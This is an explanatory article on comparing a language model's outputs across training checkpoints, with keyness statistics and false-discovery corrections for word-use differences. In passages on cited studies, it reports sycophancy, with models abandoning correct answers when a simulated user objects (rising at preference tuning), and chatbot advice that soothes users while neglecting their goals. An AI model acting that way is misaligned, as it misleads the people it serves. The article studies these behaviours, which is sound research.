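# Comparing Language Model Outputs Before and After Tuning to Find What Each Training Stage Changed

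## What does it mean to trace a behaviour to a training stage?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT in stages. They first train a model on a huge amount of ordinary writing, which produces a base model. They then tune it on examples of good answers, on judgements of which of two answers is better, and often on problems whose solutions a program can check. The resulting assistants have habits that ordinary writing does not obviously explain, such as overusing words like "nuanced" or giving way to users who are wrong. At the end of each stage, developers usually save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does). Anyone who has the checkpoints can give each one the same prompts and compare the answers to see at which stage a habit appears.

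The comparison is easy to run. What follows from it depends on which checkpoints exist and on what exactly someone claims about them.

### Answers as samples

A prompt is the text that a model receives. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a complete answer y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, to a prompt x is then a product:

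p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model's weights determine a probability distribution over all possible answers to each prompt. Training changes the weights, and a change in behaviour is a change in this distribution.

The distribution is too large to inspect in full, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of a hundred tokens. Researchers therefore work from samples. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers to every prompt from each of 13 checkpoints of one model family, over 15 tasks. A rate measured in such a corpus only estimates the rate in the distribution. If a word's true rate is 5 per 10,000 words, a corpus of 20,000 words will contain it 10 times on average, but chance could easily make the count 7 or 13. The estimate is also specific to the prompts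 used, since the same model uses different vocabulary for stories and tax advice.

### What each stage trains on

Pretraining is by far the largest stage. It adjusts the model's weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in ordinary documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining run for the Allen Institute for AI's model family of the same name. The run used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources, including academic PDFs.

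Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a much smaller, more selective data mix. In Olmo 3, the mix is 100 billion tokens, with extra weight on code, mathematics and question answering. It also includes instruction data, so the base model has already been trained on text resembling chat. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, describes the purpose of mid-training as adding new knowledge and correcting weaknesses. A short further stage, which extends the model to long documents, completes the base model.

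In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) openly documents a tuning recipe that used about 939,000 prompts at this stage. Some came from real user conversations, and others from datasets of mathematics, code, general knowledge and requests that a model should refuse. Other language models wrote many of the answers. Karouzos and colleagues note that the roughly 2.3 million examples in the reasoning branch of Olmo 3 contain reasoning from just two "teacher" models. A word habit that appears at SFT may therefore come from another model.

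Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one labelled as better, and makes that answer more probable relative to the other. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to score answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips that step and learns from the pairs directly. The labels may not reflect any person's preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that in nearly half of the pairs for Olmo 3's chat branch, the "better" answer is simply the one written by a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the "worse" answer comes from its far smaller relative, Qwen3-0.6B.

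Lambert and colleagues named the remaining stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task without an example answer to copy, a program checks its attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. In *Apertus 1.5*, a paper on the Apertus model line from Swiss public research institutions, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) compared mathematical answers with known solutions, ran code against test cases, and used a program to check whether answers obeyed explicit constraints.

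The order of training stages varies between model families. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 go from SFT to DPO to RLVR. Apertus 1.5 puts RLVR before DPO, and its smaller version ends with a brief extra stage that trains the model towards a published charter of values. Which stage produces "the final model" therefore depends on the family.

### The stage contrast

A stage contrast is the change in a measurable quantity over one training stage, such as how often a model uses a word or the share of requests it refuses. It equals the quantity's value in the checkpoint after the stage minus its value in the checkpoint from which the stage started.

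Take an invented word that occurs 2 times per 10,000 words in the base model's answers, 5 times after SFT and 9 times after DPO. The SFT contrast is +3 and the DPO contrast is +4. Subtract the base model from the DPO checkpoint and the middle value cancels out:

9 − 2 = (5 − 2) + (9 − 5)

If a model line includes an RLVR stage, the sum has a third term. The difference between a finished "instruct" model and its base is always a sum like this, even if no one has measured the terms.

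Without the SFT checkpoint, we would still see the difference of 7, but we couldn't tell how much of it came from DPO. If the SFT checkpoint were at 2, DPO would be responsible for the whole rise. If it were at 9, DPO would be responsible for none of it, and if it were at 12, DPO would have made the word less frequent. Isolating the effect of preference tuning requires comparing the checkpoints immediately before and after it.

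Successive training stages can change a behaviour in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues measured the average answer length of the larger Apertus 1.5 model on three chat benchmarks. It fell from 367 tokens to 253 during RLVR, then rose to 495 during preference tuning. Comparing only the first and last figures would show an increase of 128 tokens, which would hide the decrease of 114 during RLVR and understate the increase of 242 during preference tuning.

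Two models can also show similar total changes after changing by different amounts at each stage. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much a checkpoint's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, as a percentage of the base model's figure. In the reasoning branch of Olmo 3, this diversity changed by −62 points at SFT, −4 at DPO and +4 at RLVR. In the chat branch, it changed by −38, −23 and −5. The finished models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity, so the two branches would have looked nearly identical if only the endpoints had been compared.

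The definition compares a stage with the checkpoint it started from, which is not always the base model. The −38 for Olmo 3's chat SFT stage is measured from the base, but that stage started from the reasoning branch's SFT checkpoint, which had kept 38% of the base's diversity. Chat SFT raised this to 62%, so its contrast under the definition is about +24, not −38.

Other model families present similar problems. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, notes that the developers of InternLM2 published two untuned models and started SFT from the one without additional pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) explains that the 7B and 13B base models in OLMo 2 (7 and 13 billion weights) are merges of several mid-training runs, so there is no single run to continue.

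The measured effect of a training stage also depends on the training before it. Xu and colleagues applied nearly the same DPO recipe to two checkpoints of their 8B model and tested both on IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow checkable instructions. DPO raised the score by 5.9 points when applied straight after SFT, but by 3.8 points after RLVR, because RLVR had already produced some of the same gain.

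### Which models allow it

Few developers publish a checkpoint for each stage. The main lines that provide them are these:

| Line | Sizes | Released checkpoints, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Llama 3.1 base, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | base, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | 7B, 32B | base, SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | 7B | base, RLVR |
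| Apertus 1.5 | 8B | base, SFT, RLVR, DPO, charter stage |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70B | base, SFT, RLVR, DPO |

The Allen Institute for AI made everything in the table except Apertus and the Llama base models used for Tülu 3, which Meta made. RL-Zero is a useful comparison because it skips SFT and DPO. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first Apertus release, which already came with intermediate checkpoints and training data. Version 1.5 has a separate repository for each tuning stage.

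Partial sets of checkpoints are more common. *Not X, but When* (2026), which follows a Mandarin writing tic through training, used five families with both a base and an SFT checkpoint, and only Tülu and OLMo also had a DPO checkpoint. *Coopshift* gathered base, SFT and later checkpoints for seven lines by including older or smaller models such as Zephyr and SmolLM2. Many well-known open-weight models have fewer public checkpoints. Llama 3 came without intermediate checkpoints, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) points out, and Ettinger and colleagues observe that Qwen 3 32B has no public base model.

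Outsiders can examine only the finished version of a closed model. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of chatbot advice that soothes users but neglects their goals, found this fault mainly in older or smaller commercial models. It could not determine which training stage was responsible in those models, so it used OLMo 2 to investigate. Comparing successive commercial releases would not isolate the stage either, because two releases may differ in pretraining data, every tuning stage, and the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation.

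OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how a company's staff can use internal data to trace a behaviour. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which an outsider with enough transcripts could have found. OpenAI's staff could also see that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. They then compared reinforcement learning outputs with and without goblins, and found that the reward for the Nerdy style favoured the goblin versions in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The fine-tuning data for the later GPT-5.5 also contained many goblins. A stage contrast on GPT-5.5 might well have pointed to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). That answer would have been correct but incomplete, because the habit began with a reward used to train earlier models.

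### Difference, stage and cause

The goblin case mixes three claims that each need separate evidence: the outputs differ, the difference appears at a certain stage, and something in that stage caused it. The word's counts of 2, 5 and 9 can illustrate all three claims.

"The DPO checkpoint uses the word 4.5 times as often as the base model" describes a difference between two models' outputs. Establishing it requires two corpora generated from the same prompts, with enough text to rule out chance. The statement would be just as true if the models were unrelated.

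"The rate rose at SFT and rose again at DPO" is a localisation, and it requires measuring the checkpoint between the two stages. Which stage did more depends on whether the study measures absolute or relative change. DPO added more occurrences (4, against 3 for SFT), but SFT multiplied the rate by more (2.5, against 1.8 for DPO). A study therefore has to choose its measure before looking at the results. The answer can also differ between models in the same family. *Beyond Surface Alignment* tracked how far tuning narrows the range of plausible continuations when OLMo 2 models write stories. SFT brought the larger drop in the 7B model (42.3%, against 20.5% for DPO), while DPO brought the larger drop in the 13B model (25.6%, against 14.9% for SFT).

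"The rate rose at DPO because the preferred answers contained the word more often than the rejected ones" is a claim about cause. The rise from 5 to 9 is consistent with that claim, but also with DPO teaching the model to add closing summaries, where the word happens to be common, or with a drift that any further training on those prompts would have caused. A stage combines prompts, answers, a training objective and settings such as the number of steps, and a before-and-after comparison measures their combined effect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports 194 recall failures per 400 trials in the OLMo 2 7B base model, then 58, 49 and 48 after the successive tuning stages. Most of the drop came at the first stage, SFT, but the paper calls its comparisons observational and does not attribute the drop to the SFT objective. Doing so would require rerunning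 the stage with only the objective changed.

Blank and colleagues traced agreement with mistaken users to a training stage. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, had a simulated user object in one of 11 wordings, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and it stayed about level through RLVR. The rise therefore occurred during DPO. They then retrained that stage on pairs of answers from a larger and a smaller Qwen model. The rate was 35% when the larger model's answers were preferred and 0.6% when the labels were reversed on the same prompts and texts.

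That traces the cause to the direction of the preferences, which is a much narrower finding than "DPO makes models agree too much". The broader claim is false, because the rate fell slightly at the DPO stage in Tülu 3 8B, whose developers built their preference pairs differently.

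## How is a difference in word use between two models measured?

When two checkpoints answer the same prompts, their outputs form two collections of text, or corpora, and we want to find the words that one model uses more than the other. Linguists were working on this problem well before chatbots existed, for instance to find the vocabulary that distinguishes engineering textbooks from other academic prose. A word's keyness is the degree to which it is more typical of one corpus than of another. The corpus under study is called the target, and the baseline is called the reference. When we compare training stages, the later checkpoint's output is the target and the earlier checkpoint's output is the reference.

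*Evaluation of keyness metrics* (Sönning, 2023) tested 32 of the formulas for keyness. The formulas often rank different words highest because some measure how sure we can be that a difference exists, others measure how big it is, and a few count the texts that contain a word instead of the word's occurrences.

### The table of counts

Most of the formulas need only four counts for each word:

| | Tuned model | Base model |
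|---|---|---|
| The word | a | b |
| All other words | c | d |
| Total | n₁ | n₂ |

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports, for example, that a tuned Llama model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and its base model 0.6 times, an increase of 8,342.8%. The paper gives rates but not counts, so the counts here are reconstructed. It puts the corpora at 2.2 and 2.3 million words, but no whole number of occurrences in 2.3 million words comes to 0.6 per million. The listed rates do fit whole numbers of occurrences if the tuned corpus had about 1.77 million tokens and the base corpus about 1.64 million. If so, "nuanced" occurred 91 times in the tuned model's text and once in the base model's.

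### How much evidence there is

If both models used "nuanced" at the same underlying rate, its 92 occurrences should split roughly in proportion to the sizes of the two corpora. The expected count E for a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the total number of tokens. This gives 47.8 for the tuned model, which used the word 91 times, and 44.2 for the base model, which used it once.

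The chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps between the observed counts O and the expected counts, over all four cells:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

For "nuanced" it is about 81. The log-likelihood statistic G² uses the same observed and expected counts in a different formula:

G² = 2 Σ O × ln(O / E)

This gives a G² of about 110. G² is twice the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the counts if each model uses the word at its own rate, divided by their probability if the models share one rate. A G² of 110 means that the counts are about 7 × 10²³ times as probable with separate rates as with a shared one. If the models shared a rate and every word were an independent draw, G² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

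Linguists usually cite Dunning's *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (1993) for G². Older tests assumed that counts are normally distributed, which is a poor assumption for rare events, and rare words make up much of any real text. Dunning argued that likelihood ratios give good results with fairly small samples and nearly match the older tests where those work well. G² has since become the default. In Sönning's survey of 47 articles that used keyness, about 80% relied on it.

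G² is a poor measure of the size of a difference, though, because it also grows with the number of occurrences. Gries (2021), in *A new approach to (key) keywords analysis*, illustrates this with two imaginary corpora of a million words each. A word that occurs 100 times in one and 50 times in the other has a G² of 17.0. If both counts double, G² doubles to 34.0, although the word is still only twice as frequent in the first corpus. If the total stays at 150 but the split becomes 125 to 25, G² rises to 72.8. So a G² of 34 could come from a moderate difference in a common word or a large difference in a rare one.

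In real corpora, too, two words can have similar G² scores even when the difference in frequency is much larger for one of them. *Keyness*, an online lab exercise in text analysis, compares academic writing with fiction. "The" has a G² of 250 and "social" has 248, but "the" is only about 1.3 times as frequent in the academic texts, while "social" is about 32 times as frequent.

Researchers also decide how much text a language model generates, and this affects G². If Juzek and Ward had sampled twice as much from each model and found the same rates, the G² for "nuanced" would have been about 220, even though the models would have been no more different. Comparing G² values between studies is therefore meaningless when they use different amounts of text, and a larger G² at one training stage indicates a larger effect only if the corpora are the same size.

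### How large the difference is

The most direct measure of size is the ratio of the two rates. Its base-2 logarithm is the log ratio:

log ratio = log₂[(a / n₁) / (b / n₂)]

A log ratio of zero means a word has the same rate in both models, and each additional point means its rate in the target doubles. A word that is half as frequent in the target scores −1, so increases and decreases are measured on the same scale. "Nuanced" has a ratio of 84, which gives a log ratio of about 6.4. *Log Ratio*, a note from CASS, a corpus research centre at Lancaster, proposed the measure as a better keyword statistic than log-likelihood.

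The odds ratio divides odds instead of rates, where the odds of a word are its count divided by the count of all other words:

odds ratio = (a / c) / (b / d)

For a rare word, the count of all other words is nearly the whole corpus, so the two ratios are nearly identical. For "nuanced", both are 84.32. A percentage increase is the ratio minus one, times a hundred, so it adds no information. Sorting a list of words by any of these measures gives the same or nearly the same order.

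Ratio-based measures depend heavily on the smaller count. If the base model had produced "nuanced" three times instead of once, which could easily have happened by chance in another sample, the ratio would fall from 84 to 28 and the percentage increase from about 8,300% to about 2,700%. G² would fall only from about 110 to 97, because the tuned model's 91 occurrences would still be far more than expected if both models used the word at the same rate. An exact 95% confidence interval for the ratio in the actual sample runs from about 15 to about 3,400.

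The evidence that the tuned model uses "nuanced" more is overwhelming, but the figure of 8,342.8% is close to meaningless as a measurement because the base model used the word only once. Of the 19 words that Juzek and Ward list, 14 have a base rate of 0.6 per million, which is one occurrence. If the base model never produced a word, the percentage increase is undefined, because the formula would divide by zero.

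Sorting by ratio also favours rare words. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compares speeches on abortion by Democratic and Republican US senators. Sorting by the difference between the two rates put common words such as "to" and "the" at the top, while sorting by the log of the odds ratio put rare words such as "Chinese" and "bankruptcy" there. Common remedies are to delete common words or require a minimum number of occurrences. The paper argues that neither fixes the cause, which is that the measures ignore sampling error. Deleting common words would also delete "her", which matters in a debate about abortion, and a minimum of ten occurrences tends to produce a list of words that occurred just over ten times.

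### What a prior does

A gentler remedy is to add a small amount to each count. The simplest version adds half an occurrence, as the standard software described in R Documentation's *keyness* does when it computes the log ratio. This lowers the ratio for "nuanced" from 84 to 57. If the base model had used the word three times instead of once, the adjusted ratio would be 24 rather than 28, so the two extra occurrences change the estimate less than they would without the adjustment. The ratio can also be computed when a count is zero.

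Half an occurrence is a crude guess, since nobody expects "the" and "nuanced" to be equally common. Monroe and colleagues use an informative Dirichlet prior instead. It works like an imaginary sample of α₀ words added to each corpus, in which every word has a realistic frequency. If α is the number of times the word occurs in that sample, the difference in log-odds becomes:

δ = ln[(a + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − a − α)] − ln[(b + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − b − α)]

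An imaginary sample of 100,000 words with the same word frequencies as the two corpora combined would contain "nuanced" 2.7 times. Adding this sample to each corpus lowers the estimated odds ratio for "nuanced" from 84 to about 24. If the base model had used the word three times instead of once, the estimate would be about 15. The two extra occurrences would therefore change the estimate by a factor of 1.6, instead of 3 without the imaginary sample.

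A larger imaginary sample shrinks the estimate more, and researchers have to use their judgement to choose its size. With a million words instead of 100,000, the odds ratio for "nuanced" would be only 4. Researchers who use a prior have to report its size, and should fix it before looking at the list.

The prior alone does not separate well-attested differences from flukes. For that, Monroe and colleagues divide δ by its standard error:

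z = δ / √[1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)]

In the Senate speeches, the z-scores highlighted words that were clearly part of each party's argument, such as "women" and "right" for the Democrats and "baby" and "procedure" for the Republicans. Adding the informative prior then removed "the", "of" and "not" from the Republican top 20 and brought in words like "infant" and "alive".

When a word's count in one model is close to zero, its z-score can rise as the difference between the models shrinks. With no prior, "nuanced" has a z-score of 4.4 if the base model uses it once and 5.7 if the base model uses it three times, because the term 1/b, where b is the base model's count, dominates the standard error. The prior of 100,000 words narrows the gap (6.0 against 6.3) but doesn't close it.

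*Measuring Keyness* (Evert, 2022) describes another score, LRC, that combines the size of a difference with the strength of the evidence for it. The method calculates a confidence interval for each word's log ratio, adjusted for the number of words tested. The score is the end of the interval nearer to zero, or zero if the interval includes zero, which makes LRC a cautious estimate of the log ratio.

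The table below shows the measures for four words from Juzek and Ward's list, again with reconstructed counts. The z-scores use the prior of 100,000 words, and LRC assumes 10,000 candidate words.

| Word | Tuned count | Base count | Printed increase | Log ratio | G² | z | LRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 91 | 1 | 8,343% | 6.4 | 110 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| firstly | 211 | 4 | 4,794% | 5.6 | 243 | 9.3 | 3.1 |
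| underscore | 221 | 7 | 2,829% | 4.9 | 238 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| radar | 29 | 1 | 2,591% | 4.7 | 31 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

"Nuanced" has the largest percentage increase but ranks third on the last three measures because "firstly" and "underscore" occur more often. "Underscore" and "radar" have almost equal percentage increases, but their LRC scores are far apart. The counts support an increase of at least sevenfold for "underscore" but only about 1.3-fold for "radar".

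### Counting texts instead of words

Even that modest figure for "radar" may be too high. Juzek and Ward trace the word to a few prompts about radar, where the tuned model picked up the topic and the base model did not. An answer that has used "radar" once is much more likely to use it again, but the formulas so far treat each word in a corpus as an independent draw, so they cannot detect that the uses came from only a few prompts.

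Egbert and Biber (2019), in *Incorporating text dispersion into keyword analyses*, object that the usual calculation ignores a word's dispersion, which is its spread over the texts of a corpus. The resulting keywords are therefore often frequent without being widespread. Egbert and Biber replace the word counts in the table with the number of texts that contain the word at least once and the number that do not. The G² calculation is otherwise unchanged.

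Counting the texts that contain a word, instead of counting every use, can change G² drastically. Juzek and Ward's two models each continued 9,853 abstracts. If the tuned model's 91 uses of "nuanced" were in 91 different continuations, the G² for texts would be about 117. If they were all in ten continuations, it would be about 8.5. The G² for words is 110 either way. Which case is closer to the truth cannot be determined from the published rates alone, but at most 91 continuations, or fewer than 1%, contained "nuanced", the top word on the list.

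In an invented example from Sönning, two corpora each have ten texts of 2,000 words. A word occurs 130 times in the first corpus and 22 times in the second, but very unevenly, from 0 to 36 times per text. G² on the word counts gives a probability below one in a quadrillion that chance would produce such a gap. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the 20 texts by how often they use the word and checks whether one corpus tends to rank higher, gives a probability of 0.022. Comparing how many texts contain the word gives 0.155, because the counts, 8 in one corpus and 5 in the other, are close.

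The last figure also shows the cost of the method. A text with 36 occurrences counts the same as a text with one. Gries makes this objection with two imaginary words that each occur six times in a corpus of ten unequal parts. One occurs twice in each of the three largest parts. The other occurs four times, once and once in three of the smallest. Both have a text count of three, although the first is clearly better spread. A finer measure, the deviation of proportions (DP), compares each part's share of the word's occurrences, v, with its share of the corpus, s:

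DP = ½ Σ |v − s|

A score of 0 means that the word is spread perfectly evenly across the corpus, and scores near 1 mean that it is concentrated in a small part. The two words have scores of 0.52 and 0.81.

Wulff and Gries (2024), in *CLLT 'versus' Corpora and IJCL*, report that across six widely used corpora, a word's overall frequency accounted for 91% to 96% of the variation in the number of texts containing it. On this view, counting texts is mostly a less precise way of measuring frequency.

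Sönning's test nevertheless favours the simple difference between the shares of texts containing a word. It used 100 pairs of small corpora, comparing academic texts that averaged about 5,000 words with fiction, and checked how well each formula recovered 223 verbs from an established list of academic vocabulary. Sorting by G² on word counts recovered 48% of the verbs, while the Wilcoxon test and the simple difference each recovered 75%. The simple difference also did better than finer measures of dispersion, perhaps because a few odd texts have less effect on a yes-or-no count. The compilers of the list had used both frequency and dispersion, which gives an advantage to formulas that reflect both.

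Chatbot answers are usually far shorter than that, which weakens Gries's objection. In a continuation of 180 tokens, about the average for Juzek and Ward's tuned model, a word like "nuanced" will seldom occur more than once unless there is a fault, such as the model repeating itself. Counting the texts that contain a word, instead of every occurrence, therefore loses little information and prevents such repetition from inflating the count.

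The choice of unit still matters. Egbert, Burch and Biber (2020) found in *Lexical dispersion and corpus design* that a word's dispersion depends strongly on the parts over which one measures it, and they recommend units that are meaningful for the research question. For model output, the prompt is a safer unit than the answer. If a study draws 16 answers to every prompt, as Karouzos and colleagues did, one prompt about radar can yield 16 answers that mention radar, which are not 16 independent pieces of evidence about the model's vocabulary.

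### One score or several?

Gries thinks that the search for a single best formula is a mistake. Gries (2025), in *Not just frequency*, gives every word three scores: its frequency in the target corpus, its association with that corpus, and its dispersion there compared with the reference. Association means how strongly a word's occurrences favour the target, however many there are. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another:

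D = p₁ log₂(p₁ / s₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂ / s₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the word's occurrences that fall in each corpus, and s₁ and s₂ are the corpora's shares of all the text. For "nuanced", D is 0.86. D is in effect G² per occurrence, so generating more text does not inflate it.

An association score is not useful on its own, because a word that the tuned model used once and the base model never used would score 0.95, higher than "nuanced". Gries found the same problem in the academic part of the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English. Thousands of words, including "brucellosis" and "gyro-stabilized", had a perfect association score only because they occurred in no other part of the corpus. Sorting by dispersion brought up "results", "such" and "various", which are much more typical of academic prose. The top 50 words by G² included "staining" and "bronchial", although each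 occurred in only one text.

Reporting frequency and evenness as separate scores shows differences between words that are lost when the two scores are multiplied. In spoken British English, the product is almost the same for "pull" (375) and "chairman" (368), although "chairman" is more than twice as frequent and "pull" is much more evenly spread.

Merging the measures into one score gives a way to sort the word list, which is needed because a vocabulary has thousands of words and nobody can read three columns for each. Gries accepts this argument and offers several combined scores, including one that multiplies association by frequency and then adds dispersion. Wulff and Gries use a similar score but concede that it loses a lot of information, perhaps too much. Sönning is willing to combine rankings by weight if the weights follow from the study's purpose, but worries that blended measures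 are harder to interpret and may do well in tests only because they are blends.

The merged scores are of different kinds, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. LRC combines size with uncertainty, but the result is still a log ratio, so a score of 2.3 means that a word is at least about five times as frequent. A sum of association and dispersion has no such meaning. It can rank words, but a claim about what training changed needs the separate figures. A training stage might make a word more frequent by spreading it across many more answers or by making a few answers repeat it many times, and the combined score could be the same for both.

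### Which measure to use when the prompts are the same

Linguists designed most of these statistics for collections of unrelated texts. Two checkpoints that have answered the same prompts produce matched pairs, which allow a better comparison. With one answer per prompt from each model, one can compare the number of prompts where only the tuned model used the word with the number where only the base model did. Prompts where both models used the word, or neither did, don't show which model uses it more. With several answers per prompt, one can subtract the share of base answers containing the word from the share of tuned answers containing it for each prompt, then average the differences. Matching removes most differences in topic, but not all, because one model may repeat words from its prompts, such as "radar", more than the other.

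LRC is a good way to rank words when searching a whole vocabulary, because neither very common nor very rare words dominate the list. Evert recommends counting the texts that contain a word wherever suitable, and this usually suits short answers. G² and chi-square are better for filtering out words whose difference could be due to chance than for ranking the rest.

The most informative figures for reporting how much a particular word changed are its rate in each model and the log ratio with its confidence interval. The raw counts belong beside them, because a reader who sees that a difference of 8,342.8% comes from counts of 91 and 1 can judge how seriously to take it.

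Dividing a change among several training stages requires a measure whose values for each stage sum to its value for the whole change. Differences in rate and log ratios both meet this requirement. For the invented word that went from 2 to 5 to 9 occurrences per 10,000 words, the log ratios are 1.32 for SFT and 0.85 for DPO, which sum to 2.17 for the whole change. The word's percentage increases, 150% and 80%, do not sum to the overall increase of 350%, and G² and LRC are not additive either. If the study smooths its counts, it should use one prior for all the checkpoints, because computing a new prior from each pair would stop the log ratios from adding up.

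The share of answers containing a word is the most natural measure of what users will notice, but it depends on answer length. The larger Apertus 1.5 model's answers averaged 253 tokens before preference tuning and 495 after. A word that occurs at random once per 1,000 tokens would appear in about 22% of answers of the first length and 39% of answers of the second, even if the model's rate of use per token stayed the same. When answer lengths differ this much, a study should either report the rate per token as well or count the word only within the same number of opening tokens in each answer.

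## How many of the flagged words are false alarms?

Comparing two checkpoints means running a keyness test on every word in their answers. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of flagging a word whose use hasn't changed. If two checkpoints behave identically and their answers contain 50,000 different words, we should expect about 2,500 false alarms. The real number would be somewhat lower, because very rare words can't reach the 5% level. For example, a word that occurs five times across two corpora of equal size has a 1 in 16 (6.25%) chance of falling entirely in one of them, so even the most uneven split wouldn't be flagged.

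False alarms can also outnumber real findings when tuning did change something. Suppose that 1,000 of the 50,000 words changed and the test detects 800 of them. The 49,000 unchanged words produce 2,450 false alarms, so about three quarters of the flagged words are wrong. Evert observes that keyword studies often ignore this problem, although a single analysis may test hundreds of thousands of words.

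### Correcting for the number of tests

Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the word had not changed. The table below lists ten invented p-values in order, with the limits that three common corrections set.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0031 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
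| 3 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |
| 7 | 0.1200 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 |
| 8 | 0.3400 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 |
| 9 | 0.5800 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 |
| 10 | 0.9100 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Words flagged | 6 without correction | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.005 for ten tests. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Without it, ten independent tests of unchanged words would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

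Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It first compares the p-value of the word with the smallest one to 0.05/10. If that word passes, nine remain, so the next limit is 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on until a word fails. In the table the fourth word fails, so the method flags three.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared real. Their procedure gives each word a limit equal to its rank times 0.05/10. It starts at the bottom of the table and moves up until it reaches a p-value within its limit, then flags that word and every word above it. Here it stops at rank 5, because 0.0240 is below 0.0250. It therefore also flags the word at rank 4, even though that word's p-value is above its own limit.

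"Controlling the False Discovery Rate" gives the example of a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. Three differences were significant after a Bonferroni correction. The paper's new procedure added a fourth, a reduction in deaths with a p-value of 0.0095.

Controlling the false discovery rate is usually better for a vocabulary search than applying a Bonferroni correction. At a 5% rate, a list of 800 flagged words would contain about 40 false alarms but is still a good starting point for further checks. The Bonferroni threshold for 50,000 words is a p-value of one in a million, which would remove many real changes. The 5% rate applies to the list as a whole, so it may not hold for the few words someone later picks out as the most striking.

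Word counts are not independent. An answer that mentions "radar" will probably mention "antenna" too, and a model that writes "nuanced" may write "subtle" less often. If no word changed, this dependence doesn't affect the average number of false alarms, but it makes the number in a single comparison vary more, because one odd prompt can raise the counts of a dozen words at once. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections remain valid under any kind of dependence.

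Whether the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works when words' scores are linked depends on the kind of link. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that it works under a form of positive dependence where, roughly, a high score for one unchanged word does not make high scores for other words less likely. Words that replace each other may violate that condition. For all other cases, they proved that dividing the 5% by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m is enough, where m is the number of tests. For ten words the divisor is 2.9, which would leave two flagged words in the table. For 50,000 words it is about 11.4.

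### Why the p-values themselves are wrong

All these corrections require accurate p-values. Chi-square and G² tests on word counts often produce inaccurate ones because they don't account for the clustering of words within texts.

In *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, Kilgarriff (2005) demonstrated the effect with 820 long texts from the British National Corpus. He split them at random into two equal corpora, so there was no real difference to find. He then measured the gap between each word's observed and expected counts. This measure would average 0.5 if words occurred at random, but it averaged 18.8 for the ten most common words. A chi-square test would have flagged most of the common words as significantly different.

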